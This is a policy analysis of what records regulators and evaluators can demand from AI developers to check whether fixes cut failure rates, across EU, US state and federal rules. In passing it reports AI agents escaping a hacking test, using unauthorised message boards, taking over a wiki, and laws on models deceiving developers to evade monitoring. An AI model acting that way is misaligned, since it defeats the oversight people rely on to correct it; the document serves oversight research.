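With the incident and usage logs, the same regulator could detect a real improvement. If the fix halved the failure rate, incidents would drop from 60 to 30 over the same amount of use, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in a thousand.

Deadlines also limit what reports can cover. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies should report the most severe incidents within 24 hours and the mildest within 15 days. A report filed that soon can describe the planned fix but not its effect, so the authority would need a second report some months later.

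An authority that can demand records can answer most of the questions, if it asks for the right records and the developer still has them. NHTSA asked Waymo for lifetime totals of encounters with stopped buses, which cannot be split into periods before and after the fix. Demands also come after the event, when the developer may already have deleted the logs from the months before the fix.

Officials can have standing access without being able to read everything. For a consumer chatbot, a sensible minimum would be weekly counts of failures and exposure for each software version, plus the right to demand the underlying records for a sample. A year of these counts for five versions would fill 260 rows, none containing customers' words. Officials need the sample to check the counts, which depend on how accurately the developer's own detector identifies failures.

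### How well the objections hold up

A developer has a reason to write less in its incident log if it knows a regulator or plaintiff can read the log. If its lawyers tell staff, around the time of a fix, to log only confirmed cases, recorded failures will fall even if the fix does nothing, just as they do when a detector flags fewer conversations.

The usual reply is to protect those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect reporters from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed. This works less well for AI companies. In aviation, the person needing protection is often a pilot or a mechanic, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself and would be the likely defendant. A safe harbour that shielded it from liability to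 the people it harmed would remove one of its reasons to fix the problem. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends separating fact finding from fault finding in cyber incidents, but admits that balancing liability protection against accountability will be hard.

Usage logs are less exposed to this problem than written incident reports because software creates them automatically, but the developer still decides how long to keep them and how hard to search them for failures. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar loophole in reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing less of it. A preservation rule like GovAI's would help prevent developers from deleting logs, but it would not require them to search the logs for failures.

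Privacy, trade secrets and security are good reasons to restrict who sees the raw records, but weaker reasons to withhold the figures for a failure rate. Technical safeguards can protect much of the rest. However, someone outside the company has to read at least some conversations to check that it counted failures correctly, and conversations about overdoses or suicide are among the most private that users have.

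Removing detail to protect users or secrets can also remove what an evaluator needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each one contains many reports. If the reports give only the month of an incident, and the developer installed the fix on the 15th, an evaluator can't tell which of that month's incidents happened before the fix. The paper also warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to report less, so a regulator that asks for too much detail may get fewer reports.

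Victims as well as developers can have security concerns. Anthropic did not name most of the government agencies in its October report because the agencies feared that naming them would expose vulnerabilities. A pilot writing for CircleID, an internet policy site, proposes keeping incident reports confidential by default while publishing the lessons. Under this proposal, the company involved may flag concrete risks but should not decide alone what to publish. That seems right for the details of an attack. For a fix, the public also needs at least the failure rates, because otherwise it would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer.

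Regulators may also lack the staff to use what they receive. If the three researchers at OpenAI worked all six days, each had about 72 transcripts to review per day, some of them records of long and complicated attacks. They used AI to help with the analysis, and Mother Jones quotes a letter in which Casar notes that the researchers themselves could not rule out errors in that part of the work.

Comparing failure rates takes far less labour than reconstructing an attack. A regulator can hire outside experts, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, but it needs technical staff of its own to notice that a developer has changed its detector or its definition of a failure. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, also warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Waymo's case shows that a right to records does not guarantee a quick verdict. NHTSA could compel answers and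 knew of violations after the patch by January 2026, but it did not open its query into the remedy until November, though understaffing may not be the reason.

The last objection is that voluntary schemes can work. The best-known example comes from US aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Other countries and industries have copied the model.

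That is good evidence that people will report when they feel safe, but it does not help much with checking fixes. NASA cautions that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary. The scheme is good at revealing new kinds of failure, and it operates alongside mandatory accident investigations and flight recorders. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to propose a similar combination of mandatory and voluntary channels for AI.

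Voluntary access to AI companies can also be extensive. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to internal models and non-public information. Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This is probably more access than most legislatures would be willing to require. But a company can withdraw it, and the developers whose fixes most need checking are unlikely to be the first to offer it.

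### Whether independent evaluators should have the same right

A legal right to records is easier to justify for a regulator than for an independent evaluator. A regulator answers to a legislature and the courts, and the law can bind its staff to secrecy. An evaluator may be a university group, a nonprofit or a consulting firm. If the law gave every such body a right of access, a developer might have to open its logs to a rival's contractor or to a group with poor security. If the law covered only approved bodies, whoever approved them could exclude inconvenient critics.

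Evaluators are still worth involving because they often have expertise that regulators lack and can publish findings that a regulator would rather keep quiet. When they work by invitation, though, the developer can control what they say. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the METR reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions, which makes the review somewhat more trustworthy. But readers can't know about reviews that a company vetoed, so those published under such terms may be more favorable than the full set.

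Anthropic's October arrangement improves on this. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. A regulator could copy those terms, but it would also need to add a fixed duration and a scope that includes the fix, which a voluntary arrangement lacks.

Evaluators also ask for much more than counts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, partly to judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such access is proportionate after a serious breach, but excessive for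 checking whether a pharmacy chatbot gives fewer unsafe doses than it did in May.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the regulator to hold the right of access and appoint evaluators to use it under the same duties of secrecy. Arnold and Llerena's proposal works this way, since their federal body could partner with groups like METR. The arrangement is weak if the regulator does not want to investigate. After the Hugging Face breach, California's officials said that the state's threshold had not been met, so an evaluator who relied on the regulator's powers would have had no right of access. Even then, requiring developers to publish failure and exposure counts would give outsiders a starting point.

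### Does access make failures rarer?

AI has no track record to examine. The state reporting laws are new, and the most prominent incident since they appeared fell outside California's. Sidhu and colleagues write that collecting incident information does not by itself lead to learning or reduce risk. Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for lessons about design, but did not measure how many failures each system prevented. Even the US Defense Department, with its long experience of accidents, was still seeking a better understanding of near misses in 2025, when it commissioned CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting*.

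A reporting duty's effect on failures is hard to measure because the duty also changes the share of failures that are recorded. Suppose a new duty raises that share from 30% to 60%, and the attention it brings cuts the true number of failures from 100 a year to 75. Recorded failures would rise from 30 to 45, a 50% increase, even though actual failures fell by a quarter. Researchers can measure the duty's effect only in a sector where failures were measured in the same way before and after the duty began.

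Drinking water comes close. From the late 1990s, US law required water suppliers to send customers annual reports listing any violations of safety standards. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, comparing larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, with smaller ones, which did not. In a 2008 paper, they estimated that the mailing requirement cut the larger suppliers' total violations by 30 to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57%.

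That is a large effect, but the study tested a duty to publish test results. The state already received those results, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a regulator gains access to records it could not see before. The effect may also depend on customers being able to complain to a local supplier, and on suppliers having to test their water by standard methods. Developers have no standard method for counting their chatbots' unsafe replies, and publishing those counts could reward the company that searches for them least.

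## Laws that give authorities the records

No AI law yet requires developers to send an authority regular measurements of their failures, as the Massachusetts water suppliers had to send their test results. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its duties to keep and hand over logs do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. NHTSA has the strongest right of any US authority to records about an AI system, under a 1966 vehicle safety law.

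Most rules that target AI are recent. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI systems as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety parts of products that need an outside check before sale, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes the act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. The act calls the developer the *provider*.

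The pharmacy chatbot may be a medical device, and therefore high-risk, if its maker presents it as a tool for choosing treatments. If the maker presents it as customer service, it probably falls outside the high-risk category, even if it gives customers the same answers.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An authority could use such a log to count how often the system was used. Other high-risk systems have no such minimum, so their logs could contain every failure without showing how often people used the system.

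Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system and immediately tell the provider and the authority if they identify a serious incident. Article 21 lets an authority obtain the provider's logs by sending a reasoned request.

Six months is too short for checking most fixes. Suppose the chatbot company installs its fix on 15 June and deletes each log after exactly six months. The regulator wants to compare the three months before the fix with the three months after. If it requests the logs on 15 September, it gets the whole period, including about 60 unsafe replies from before the fix. A month later, about 40 of those are left, and by 15 December there are none. But Article 18 makes providers keep their technical documentation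 for ten years, so the regulator could still read the plan for monitoring the chatbot long after the company had deleted the monitoring data.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The amendment was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

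The market surveillance authorities that are supposed to request the logs are also behind schedule. Member states had to set them up by 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) predicted that most would miss the deadline and that the process would continue for months or years.

### Reports of serious incidents

The Omnibus did not delay Articles 72 to 74, which cover monitoring after sale, incident reports and the authorities' powers. Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. Without the Omnibus, they would have applied to AI in regulated products a year later.

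Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. A provider that did this well would know its failure rate before and after a fix. But the data stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them, and the article does not prescribe any particular measure. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. The template could usefully ask for failure and exposure counts, although the Omnibus preamble describes it as voluntary.

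Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024), the provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone died, and within two days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authority, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hamper a later search for the cause. After that, the article doesn't require it to keep a working copy of the old version, which an evaluator would need to test the old and new versions side by side.

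Article 74 gives authorities access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system and, under stricter conditions, to its source code. These records help to explain a failure but don't show how often it happens in use. CMS points out that authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. A regulator that wants to check a year later whether failures have returned should therefore name that check as a purpose of its request.

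Article 73's reporting duty starts in August 2026, but it may apply to almost nobody until December 2027. As amended, Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the logging duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that. Every high-risk system sold today meets that description. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole act except its bans on certain practices, so it includes Article 73. A court might read it more narrowly, because otherwise there was little point in starting the reporting duty in August 2026.

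Once the cut-off has passed, a fix that significantly changes an exempt system's design brings the system under the act, including the logging duties. Providers that want to avoid this have a reason to choose a small patch over a redesign, or to describe a redesign as a small patch. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for Article 73 on 26 September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), and closed it on 7 November. As of December, the guidelines did not appear to be final. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

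Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes one event, and for giving users, researchers and civil society groups no way to report. They are concerned with harm that builds up through interactions between AI systems. The same assumption also makes it harder to judge fixes to a single system such as the pharmacy chatbot, whose failures are frequent but rarely reportable individually.

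### What the Commission can demand about general-purpose models

The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable ones, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", must track and document serious incidents and report them to the office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

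Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that these providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can access the model through a technical interface or examine its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

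Article 91 is broad enough to cover failure and exposure counts if they relate to one of the provider's duties. The Commission could probably ask OpenAI how many test runs it did before and after tightening its test environments, and in how many agents escaped, because loss of control over a model is a systemic risk. The Commission would struggle to justify the same request about wrong painkiller doses.

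The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures in late August, and by October was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, including Chinese firms. The responsible unit has roughly one employee per company, based on the staff of 36 reported by TNW, a technology news site. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the AI Office still relies mainly on informal talks with companies and will use its formal powers where talks fail.

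The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over finished AI systems, as opposed to models. These powers cover systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The new Article 75a lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to keep all data needed to assess its compliance. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion.

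The order to keep data is probably the most useful of these powers for checking a fix, since it can stop a provider from deleting records from before the fix. But it covers only data needed to assess whether the provider meets its duties under the AI Act. The provider of a general chatbot that is not high-risk has few such duties. It must mainly tell users that they are talking to a machine, mark generated content and avoid prohibited practices. An order to keep conversations about medicine doses would be hard to justify under any of these duties.

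If the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules and orders it to correct the violation, Article 75c requires the company to describe its corrective measures once it has implemented them. That would show that a fix is installed, but the article doesn't require evidence that failures became rarer.

A scientific panel of outside experts advises the Commission. It has 60 members, according to Arab48. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that seems to pose a risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work, but it can't demand records itself. Its members see records only if the Commission shares them or appoints the members to carry out an evaluation.

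### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the detail about incident reports is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what signatories must report. The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and the provider's recommendations to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safety measures that failed, and patterns found through monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as figures on near misses.

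The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

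This is the best reporting schedule in any of the AI rules because it continues after the developer has responded. Whether the reports can show that a fix worked depends on what the provider counts. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's maker had to report under the Code and treated the incident as resolved on the day it installed the fix. In the next 60 days, the chatbot would have about 200,000 conversations about doses. It would give about 40 unsafe replies if the fix did nothing and about 20 if the fix halved the failure rate. The final report could contain useful evidence if it included all unsafe replies and the number of conversations. If it included only injuries, it would probably list none whether or not the fix worked.

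The Code does not require an exposure figure. It covers near misses only when they seem connected to the reported incident, and "aggregate data" could mean a single total. The Commission could improve this without new legislation by adding fields for exposure and software version to its reporting template.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code makes wider use of near misses inside the company. They can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Signatories should therefore have records of near misses that the Commission could request, even though they do not routinely send it these records.

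The Hugging Face breach seems to fit the Code's five-day category. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so it would have had until 25 July to report. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it told them within about a day of discovering its agents' role. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required a report of this breach but may not require one for future incidents.

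OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents took over. The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which provision it came under. A Commission spokesperson said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. Hennis doubts that the event met the act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. If cautious providers report events that others would leave out, the number of reports partly reflects their caution.

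### State laws and the Hugging Face threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest models reach. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

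The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, becomes real and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
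- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The first three categories require actual harm, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach or damage near $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. The agents had used unauthorised message boards and escaped from a test of their hacking ability. That test was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests does not clearly apply. The officials presumably concluded either that the agents had not deceived OpenAI or that their behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both conclusions are disputable, and LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear whether the breach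 was reportable.

A report under SB 53 must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to mention a fix, the software version or exposure. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could include counts of escapes and test runs, but the law does not require them.

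New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline is better for containing an attack but makes no difference to checking a fix. According to LawAI, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. If officials in New York and Illinois read the definition as California's did, an event like the Hugging Face breach would go unreported in all three states.

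### Federal powers and voluntary practices

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a September 2026 explainer by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, so it is of little use for judging whether a fix worked.

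CNA also mentions the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which can act against companies whose claims about safeguards prove inaccurate. A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is such a claim. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports about their business without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, and asked how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. For a consumer chatbot, this is probably the nearest American equivalent to NHTSA's letter to Waymo. But the FTC chooses whether to use this power, and no rule requires chatbot companies to keep their conversation logs in case it does.

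Congress was considering two proposals in September. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm resulted. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach much more clearly than California's law did. The other would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. It would be more useful than the first for checking fixes if "evidence" included failure rates after a precaution took effect.

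On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order tells agencies to write this in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the government news site ExecutiveGov. The guidance is not limited to systems smarter than people.

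Under the ten practices summarised by National Law Review, an "SI control incident" is a case in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, and a "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. After an incident, developers should keep the model's weights, records of blocked actions, and tamper-proof, time-stamped logs. Before restarting the agents, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

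Replaying an incident is a good test of a fix because it shows whether the new controls stop the same sequence of actions. Agents may still escape another way, so a developer would also have to count escapes per test run afterwards. No statute in this section requires replays or anything like them. The guidance recommends voluntarily reporting incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, but it does not recommend reporting the number of runs.

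The word "uninstructed" could also distort a comparison, because the definition leaves out cases in which an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read. If a developer classified more escapes as attacks after its fix, its count of control incidents would fall even if agents escaped just as often. Evaluators should therefore ask for records of escapes classified as attacks as well as control incidents.

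National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If courts agree, a developer that deleted its logs after an incident would find it harder to show that it had taken such care. For now, the guidance gives the agencies no right to see any records.

### What NHTSA can demand from car companies

NHTSA's main power, 49 U.S.C. § 30166, is not limited to particular kinds of incident. It lets the agency inspect vehicles and records, order companies to answer questions, and require manufacturers to keep records that help it decide whether they comply with vehicle safety law. The agency used it to ask Waymo for data on its cars' encounters with school buses. NHTSA can request exposure data in any form it can reasonably justify, and it sets the deadline in each request. Federal rules also require manufacturers to keep records about malfunctions for at least five years,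 ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

After a recall, manufacturers normally file quarterly reports on how many vehicles have received the remedy. These reports do not measure whether the remedy works. In Waymo's school bus recall, the figure was of little use because every car had the software fix before the recall began.

NHTSA's "early warning" rules come closer to providing the data needed for a comparison. Larger vehicle manufacturers must report each quarter how many death and injury claims, complaints and warranty claims they have received, and how many vehicles they produced. The agency can therefore calculate claims per vehicle for each model and see whether the rate changes. The number of vehicles is a rough measure of exposure, particularly for robotaxis, and small fleets are exempt from full reporting. But the rules show that a regulator can routinely collect data on both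 failures and exposure.

The Standing General Order on automated driving, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, also requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use shortly before or during the crash. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, and they report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to keep the software version confidential. If it does, outsiders can't tell which crashes happened before an update and which happened after.

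The order's two larger gaps for judging fixes are that it does not require companies to report miles driven and that it covers only crashes. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin without hitting anyone, so the order did not require Waymo to report those violations.

### A right of access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, comes closest to giving independent evaluators a right of access. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves them, it orders the platform to give them access. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request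 on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Researchers may use this route to assess, among other things, whether a platform's measures against risks are adequate and effective. None of the AI rules described above gives outsiders a right to see company records for this purpose. Approved researchers must publish their results free of charge, so a company cannot suppress an unfavourable finding.

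Researchers have only been able to apply through this route since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Experience with a simpler right in the same article, access to data that are already public on a platform, is discouraging. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Platforms will probably resist sharing internal records even more than public data.

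It is also unclear how far the right extends to AI. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. The Commission can more easily reach chatbots inside designated platforms. In January 2026 it used the Digital Services Act to order X to keep its documents about Grok, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. X was changing Grok's safeguards at about the same time, so an order like this can preserve evidence from before and after a fix.

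### What the laws yield for a before-and-after comparison

The table compares the regimes as of December 2026. "On request" means the authority can probably get the information if it asks for it specifically.

| Regime | Trigger and deadline | What must be handed over | Kept for | Who may see it | Exposure | Follow-up on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs (Articles 12, 19, 21, 26), from December 2027 | Reasoned request | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | National authorities, AI Office | Certain only for remote biometric identification | On request |
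| AI Act incident reports (Article 73) | Serious incident; 2, 10 or 15 days | Report, investigation, corrective action | No separate period | National authorities, AI Office | No | Action taken, not its effect |
| Commission powers over general-purpose models (Articles 91, 92) | Request or evaluation; deadline in the request | Documents, other information, access to the model | Depends on the document | Commission and the experts it appoints | On request, if tied to a duty | On request, if tied to a duty |
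| Code of Practice | Serious incident; 2 to 15 days | Nine items, including root cause and related near misses | At least 5 years | AI Office, national authorities as appropriate | No | Updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident; 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, reasons, short description, whether use was internal | No rule for logs | State officials; anonymised public summary | No | No |
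| FTC special reports | FTC order; deadline in the order | Answers to the FTC's questions | No rule for chatbot logs | FTC | On request | On request |
| NHTSA, 49 U.S.C. § 30166 | NHTSA request; deadline in the request | Records, answers, video, tests | At least 5 years for malfunction records | NHTSA; redacted public copy | On request | On request; quarterly counts of repaired vehicles |
| NHTSA Standing General Order | Crash; 5 days or monthly | Crash report | Not the order's main concern | NHTSA; public, with redactions | No | Only through later crashes |
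| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved research request | Platform data needed for the research | No general period | Approved researchers, regulators | On request | Yes, a permitted research purpose |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Incident and near-miss information | Long enough to investigate | NIST and NSA | No | Replay before restart |

None of the AI-specific regimes requires developers to routinely report both the number of failures and the amount of use from before and after a fix. Those with fixed deadlines produce reports of single events, usually after someone has been harmed. An authority can get the figures for a failure rate only by requesting them itself, and the result depends on how well it words the request and whether it sends it before the developer deletes the old logs. The most sensible course is to order the developer, on the day the fix is announced,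 to preserve its logs, and then to request weekly counts of failures and uses by software version.

The existing routine exposure figures come from older kinds of regulation, such as NHTSA's early warning rules and California's requirement that companies testing driverless cars report their mileage. Legislators could add similar requirements to AI law. Most current requirements would not cover the pharmacy chatbot. If its maker doesn't present it as a medical device, the AI Act requires no log of its unsafe replies, the state laws apply only to far larger harms, and an American regulator would see its failure rate only if the FTC chose to ask for it.

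## Arranging access without exposing users or secrets

Outsiders can check a fix with a few totals and a sample of conversations, but the pharmacy chatbot's logs also contain customers' questions about overdoses and addiction. The table lists six ways to give outsiders what they need, from least to most revealing.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What the evaluator can establish | What stays unknown | How the developer can game it |
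|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The developer's own counts | A few figures, open to everyone | The failure rate the developer claims | Whether the counts are right | Narrow the definition of failure; publish the best months |
| Noisy totals | The same counts plus random noise | Slightly wrong figures | A large change | A small change; whether the counts are right | Add more noise than privacy requires |
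| Queries the evaluator writes and the developer runs | The evaluator's questions, the developer's logs | A total for each answer | Rates for failures the developer did not choose to measure | Whether the software judged each conversation correctly | Leave out some customers or weeks |
| De-identified random sample | Conversations drawn by lot, without names | The conversations | A failure rate by the evaluator's own definition | Very rare failures; whatever the redaction removed | Swap records; redact too much |
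| Secure room or on-site inspection | Evaluators, who read full records under supervision | Notes and totals that the company has checked | Whether the developer classified particular conversations correctly | What the developer left out of the room | Limit the time; choose the records |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators with access like that of staff | Reports, with redactions | How the company counts failures and decides that a fix works | Whatever the contract excludes | Choose a friendly evaluator; narrow the scope |

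### Totals, with and without noise

Published totals are easy to produce and expose almost nobody. Stein and colleagues point to a British model for collecting them regularly, in which payment companies send aggregated data to the national statistics office. But a single total can hide important differences. According to MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, researchers who pooled 24,521 conversations from seven datasets found that company reports tended to miss differences between a company's own models. If users move from a bad model to a better one, the company's overall failure rate falls even if its fix to the bad model did nothing.

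More detailed totals solve that problem but can identify people. If a table shows one unsafe reply about a rare drug in a small town in one week, neighbours may be able to guess who asked. *Differential privacy* protects against this by adding random noise to each figure. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the US digital rights organisation CDT, lists it among the techniques that might let researchers use chat logs safely.

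The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing any one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72. At ε = 1 that factor is 2.7. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.1, so any result is almost as likely with a given person's data as without it. For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε.

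Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gave unsafe doses to 24 people in the three months before the fix and 9 in the three months after, and that the same number of people asked about doses in each period. Each person is counted at most once across both periods, so no one can change either count by more than 1.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise in each count | 1.4 | 14 |
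| Standard deviation of the noise in the difference between them | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that the noisy figures show no improvement | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 5 |

At ε = 1 the noise hardly matters. Chance alone gives the difference of 15 a standard deviation of about 5.7, and the noise raises it to 6.1. At ε = 0.1 the noise hides the effect. The published figures could easily be 11 before and 22 after, and the second figure would be below zero about one time in five.

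Limiting each person to one count keeps the noise low. If one customer could account for ten unsafe replies, the same protection would need ten times as much noise, so the count at ε = 1 would be as noisy as it is now at ε = 0.1. Repeated publication also weakens privacy. Ten releases of the same count at ε = 0.1 weaken it as much as one release at ε = 1, but their average has noise of about 4.5 instead of 1.4.

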